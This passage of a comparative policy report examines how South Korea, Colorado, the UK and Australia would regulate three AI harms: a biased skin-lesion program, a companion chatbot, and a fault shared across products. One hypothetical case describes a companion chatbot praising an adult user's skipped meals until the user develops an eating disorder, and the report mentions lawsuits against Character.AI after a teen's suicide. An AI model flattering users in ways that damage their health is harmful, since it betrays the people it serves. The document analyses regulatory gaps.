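The ban on nudifiers closed one gap by adding an entry to the EU's lists. If the other gaps exist only because of what those lists leave out, a country with different lists, or none, shouldn't have them. South Korea, Colorado, the United Kingdom and Australia are a useful test because they regulate AI differently. South Korea sorts AI by area of use and computing power, and Colorado sorts it by the kind of decision it influences. The UK and Australia rely on regulators and laws that existed before AI.

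Three harms from earlier sections serve as test cases:

- A certified skin-lesion program misses more cancers in patients with darker skin.
- A companion chatbot praises an adult's skipped meals, and the user develops an eating disorder.
- One general-purpose model has a fault that appears at the same time in toys, medical software and other products from many companies.

From August 2028, the program's maker will have to look for bias in the EU. It isn't clear that anybody there has to look for the chatbot's harm, and nobody has to look for a fault that products share.

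### South Korea's broader list

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties for sensitive uses already apply, while the EU's are still a year away. The Act calls these uses "high-impact". Article 2, in CSET's 2025 translation (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*), names ten areas, including medical devices, transport, energy and student assessment. A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights.

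The Korean list covers some systems that the EU's omits. It includes government decisions that affect the public, such as checking people's qualifications, so it should cover software that scores applications for market-stall permits. It also includes judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". Those are only examples, so software that decides health insurance claims could qualify too. The EU's gaps for permits and insurance claims therefore come from the wording of its list, and broader wording can close them.

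The broad wording also makes the list harder to apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) describes continuing confusion over what counts as high-impact. It also reports that by September 2026 the government's help desk had received 461 online queries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency duties. A company that can't tell whether its system is high-impact may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which generally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once. The EU has no comparable procedure.

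High-impact systems need a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users and a named human supervisor. But the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which filled in the Act's details, treated these duties as fulfilled if a company had taken "identical or similar measures" under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act. The EU's version is stricter, because the Commission can limit a duty only where product law protects people at least as well. If "similar" can mean an accuracy test on all patients together, the maker of the skin-lesion program might never have to compare results by skin tone.

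A hospital may not have any duties either. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company that connects another firm's language model to its own customer chatbot is an "AI business operator" under the Act, but that having staff use AI for internal work doesn't by itself make a company one. It is unclear which of these a hospital resembles when its doctors use a certified program. Under the Act, business operators also need only make an effort to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights, whereas the EU will require public bodies that use listed systems to do such an assessment.

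Companion chatbots aren't on the Korean list. Their providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but that wouldn't have helped the user in the example. Korea could add these chatbots more easily than the EU could, because Article 2 lets the government name further areas by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU would probably need a new law.

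Korean law also leaves a gap for faults in a model that many products share. Its safety duties for powerful models apply only to those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A smaller model can be in thousands of products without its developer having any of these duties.

The draft decree may even have made shared faults harder to find. To avoid duplicate regulation, it treated a service provider's duties as fulfilled once the developer had met its own. In a made-up example, suppose 200 companies offer services built on one diagnostic program, and each would have an independent 5% chance of finding a hidden fault if it did its own checks. If all of them check, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If only the developer checks, and it is ten times as likely as any one company to find the fault, the chance is 50%.

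### How firmly Korea enforces the law

The South Korean government promised at least a year without fines. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and for most high-impact duties a company risks a fine only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. The ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Investigations this limited will rarely find biased permit software.

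IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, which assessed an early draft of the decree, called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". That seems a fair description of 2026, though companies may still have changed their products to prepare for later enforcement.

The Act gives victims little to rely on. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticized the law for leaving it unclear who owes which duty. Kang also found the procedures inadequate for assigning responsibility and compensating people when an AI system causes an accident while acting on its own.

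Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would classify software that assigns work and manages staff as high-impact. Another would have the government designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. A third would count children among the groups vulnerable to AI, which would require the government to prepare policies to protect them. Those policies might lead to rules for companion chatbots, but the bill itself wouldn't make the chatbots' providers look for harm.

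In November, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. It made an exception for defence and security, which the Act excludes and which will get a separate law, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The EU also excludes military AI but has left any replacement rules to its member states.

### What remains of Colorado's law

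Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It would have required the developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It requires notices and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law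 Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Under the four-part test, Colorado still has a law but no longer imposes a duty to look.

Colorado's law covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It avoids one of the EU's problems because coverage depends on what a tool does in the decision. If an employer ranks job applicants with a general office assistant, the EU has to work out what the assistant's provider intended. Unlike the EU, Colorado also doesn't limit insurance to life and health policies.

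Colorado's insurance law gives drivers more protection. A 2021 statute forbids insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and requires them to test for such discrimination. Since October 2025, the state's rules under that statute have covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers. These duties are firmer than the "reasonable efforts" EIOPA expects from insurers in the EU.

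The law on automated decisions covers the three test cases less well. A lesion program may influence how soon a patient sees a dermatologist, which could count as a decision about health care. The patient might then get a notice and some rights, but nobody would have to compare error rates by skin tone. Even the 2024 Act wouldn't have required that, because it exempted systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared. Neither a companion chatbot nor a talking toy makes an important decision about its user, so both fall outside the new law.

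So far, the federal government has influenced state AI laws mostly through pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order. Goodwin links the repeal to worries about overregulation, citing the administration's efforts and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. The EU's delay can't have been much of a cause, since its negotiators agreed on it only a week before Polis signed the repeal. Critics in Colorado had been trying to weaken the law for longer, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

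An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override it and a court could suspend it. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over Colorado's law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case might delay the law's new start date. The December order also called for a federal law that would replace state AI rules but leave child safety rules in place, so state laws on children's chatbots may be more likely to survive than laws on biased decisions.

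### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

The UK has no general AI law. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Because the UK has no list of risk categories, no harm can fall outside one, and each regulator can act on AI within its own field. The UK should therefore be a good test of whether lists cause the gaps.

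Several reviews have found gaps anyway. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, reported that large parts of the UK economy, including recruitment, were unregulated or only partly regulated for AI. The Institute still saw "big gaps" when it gave evidence to Parliament in late 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, published that inquiry's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. The committee held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It found the law "patchy and confused", and objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use AI, even though those organisations are often less able to spot or prevent harm.

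In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights attributes much of the problem to timing. It says the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once somebody uses a system, and that regulators can't test a system before its release or stop the release. So a British regulator may be free to act on any AI harm in its field, but usually only after the system is in use.

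*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include a dedicated AI law, a single regulator and a ban on AI that infers emotions. The proposed law would sort systems into risk classes, much like the EU's, and classification alone could leave the same gaps. But the committee also wants everyone in the supply chain to exercise due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, in proportion to their role and the gravity of the risk. A developer of permit software would then have to look for bias even if the law's risk classes did not mention permits.

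*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in how the UK regulates the most advanced AI models. They include no legal power to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting, no power to stop a release, and inadequate liability and redress. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release only because companies let it. The committee recommended, among other things, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

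Both committees favour a broad duty of this kind, but neither has had to show how it would work in practice. A developer would need to know how much harm is acceptable, and the first gap the business committee lists is that the government hasn't defined this.

The government has defended its reliance on existing law, most directly when the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, answered questions from the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Its formal reply to the September report was due on 14 November and had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The clearest answer so far came indirectly on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. International agreement will come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises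 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government plans to seek that agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027, though an agreement on human control would do little for the patient whose melanoma was missed.

### British law on the three harms

Britain has a rule for the biased device that none of the other regimes clearly matches. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied it to face recognition software used by South Wales Police. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The court ruled that this broke the law, even though nobody had proved the software was biased, and it didn't accept the manufacturer's trade secrets as an excuse.

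An NHS hospital has the same duty, so it would be hard for one to use a skin-lesion program without asking how well the program works on darker skin. The duty applies because the hospital is a public body, whatever the software's risk class, so it also covers a council's permit software. But it doesn't bind private clinics in their private work, and because it requires only "due regard", a hospital that considers the evidence properly may still buy the program.

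British law covers companion chatbots poorly. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search services and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that offer either function, but many companion chatbots offer neither. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would do little for the user in the example, because most praise for an adult's skipped meals would probably be lawful. A claim for compensation is also uncertain, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't clearly treat software as a product.

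British law has a tool for shared faults, but only in finance. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then set rules for it and test it directly. Designation depends on how many firms rely on the supplier, which the EU's threshold for powerful models does not take into account. In a January 2026 report, the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted that the Treasury had designated no suppliers more than a year after the regime began. The committee also criticised the financial regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

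### Australia's reviews

In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The consultation found existing laws inadequate, according to the legal scholar Henry Fraser, but the minister behind the proposal lost the post in May 2025. The *National AI Plan* of December 2025 dropped the idea of a separate AI law, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Region (2025) reported that the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, described the guardrails as on hold.

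The Australian government now reviews existing laws one at a time. Completed and ongoing reviews cover consumer law, privacy, copyright, health care and medical device software, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. This is the closest any of the four governments has come to looking for gaps before legislating.

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* concluded that the Australian Consumer Law, combined with other laws, can still protect people who buy AI products and services. The government will consult the states on what the law firm Maddocks calls minor clarifying and technical changes.

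The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after reviewing its regulation of medical device software. It found the framework largely sound but wanted clearer definitions, including of who counts as the manufacturer of software that changes after sale.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier consultation. The guardrails would have required companies to test systems and manage risks in advance, whereas the consumer law mostly gives people rights once something has gone wrong. It can do that well without requiring those precautions. Separate reviews could also miss a harm that none of them covers, such as one model failing in a toy and a medical device at once.

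Courts have done little to test the reassuring findings. *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single*, an article from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, reports almost no AI cases on negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. It also lists at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory AI policies in Australian governments alone.

Australia has some of the most direct rules on companion chatbots, and they came from online safety law. Industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 have applied since March 2026 and require AI companions to keep children out of conversations about sex, suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. An adult who worries about food isn't covered and would have to rely on consumer law, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from safety defects.

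### The results side by side

The table shows the main provision for each harm in December 2026, or from January 2027 for Colorado.

| | Biased certified device | Companion chatbot, adult user | Fault in a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-impact under Article 2, but device law may be enough (draft decree, Article 26(5)) | Notice that it is AI (Article 31) | Safety duties only from 10²⁶ operations (Article 32 and draft decree) |
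| Colorado | Perhaps notice and consumer rights (SB 26-189); FDA rules | Outside SB 26-189; lawsuits only | No duty in SB 26-189 to look across products |
| United Kingdom | Device law; public hospitals must consider bias (Equality Act, section 149) | Some chatbots, mainly for illegal content (Online Safety Act) | Only in finance (critical third parties) |
| Australia | Device law; discrimination claims afterwards | Compensation for safety defects (Australian Consumer Law) | The same, one product at a time |

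Everywhere, device law covers the biased program but an acceptable average can hide a worse result for one group. Once it applies, the EU's duty to examine data for bias will do more than any of the four regimes to make the manufacturer look for it. Britain's equality duty already applies, and it is better for regulating how the hospital uses the program. The two duties would work well together, since neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can find every cause of unequal care. Colorado has moved the other way by repealing its duty, although that duty would probably have exempted the program anyway.

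Sorting AI by use or by decision works poorly for companion chatbots, because nobody is making a decision about the user and friendship isn't a sector with its own regulator. Korea's list, Colorado's list of decisions and Britain's sectoral regulators therefore all miss the same harm for the same reason the EU does.

Rules written specifically for companion chatbots do better. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of these chatbots to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It also lets injured users sue. Such a law covers only the harms its drafters thought of, which may not include eating disorders. But it requires companies to act before harm occurs, and California could pass it without first classifying all other AI.

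None of the laws examined here deals well with a fault in a model that many products use. Each one places duties on a single company for a single product, decision or very powerful model. Britain's critical third-party rules come closest because they are based on how many firms depend on one supplier. A similar rule for toys or medical software would first need a register of which products use which model.

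The gaps in the EU's list of uses therefore come partly from how it was drafted, since Korea's law covers permits and Colorado's covers motor insurance. The gaps for companion chatbots and shared models come from how laws divide responsibility. Britain and Australia have no list of high-risk AI, but they have these gaps too because their older laws divide responsibility by sector and by product.

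### What nobody has tested yet

Most of these comparisons rest on legal text. South Korea's grace period on fines runs until at least January 2027, and nobody knows how its ministry will interpret "similar measures" when a patient complains about a certified device. Colorado's law hasn't taken effect. The EU's duty to check data for bias, the strongest in the comparison, won't apply to products for more than a year and a half.

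The firmer evidence comes from older or narrower laws. The South Wales Police ruling shows that a British court will enforce a duty to look for bias, though the case concerned face recognition and no court has applied that duty to a skin-cancer program. In October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered four companion chatbot companies, including the one behind Character.AI, to explain how they protect children. Replies to such orders can show regulators what companies check, but not how many users are harmed.

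American families have sued without waiting for an AI law. In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who killed herself in 2023, sued Character.AI. The company and Google agreed to settle this case and the Florida one together, so no jury ruled on either.
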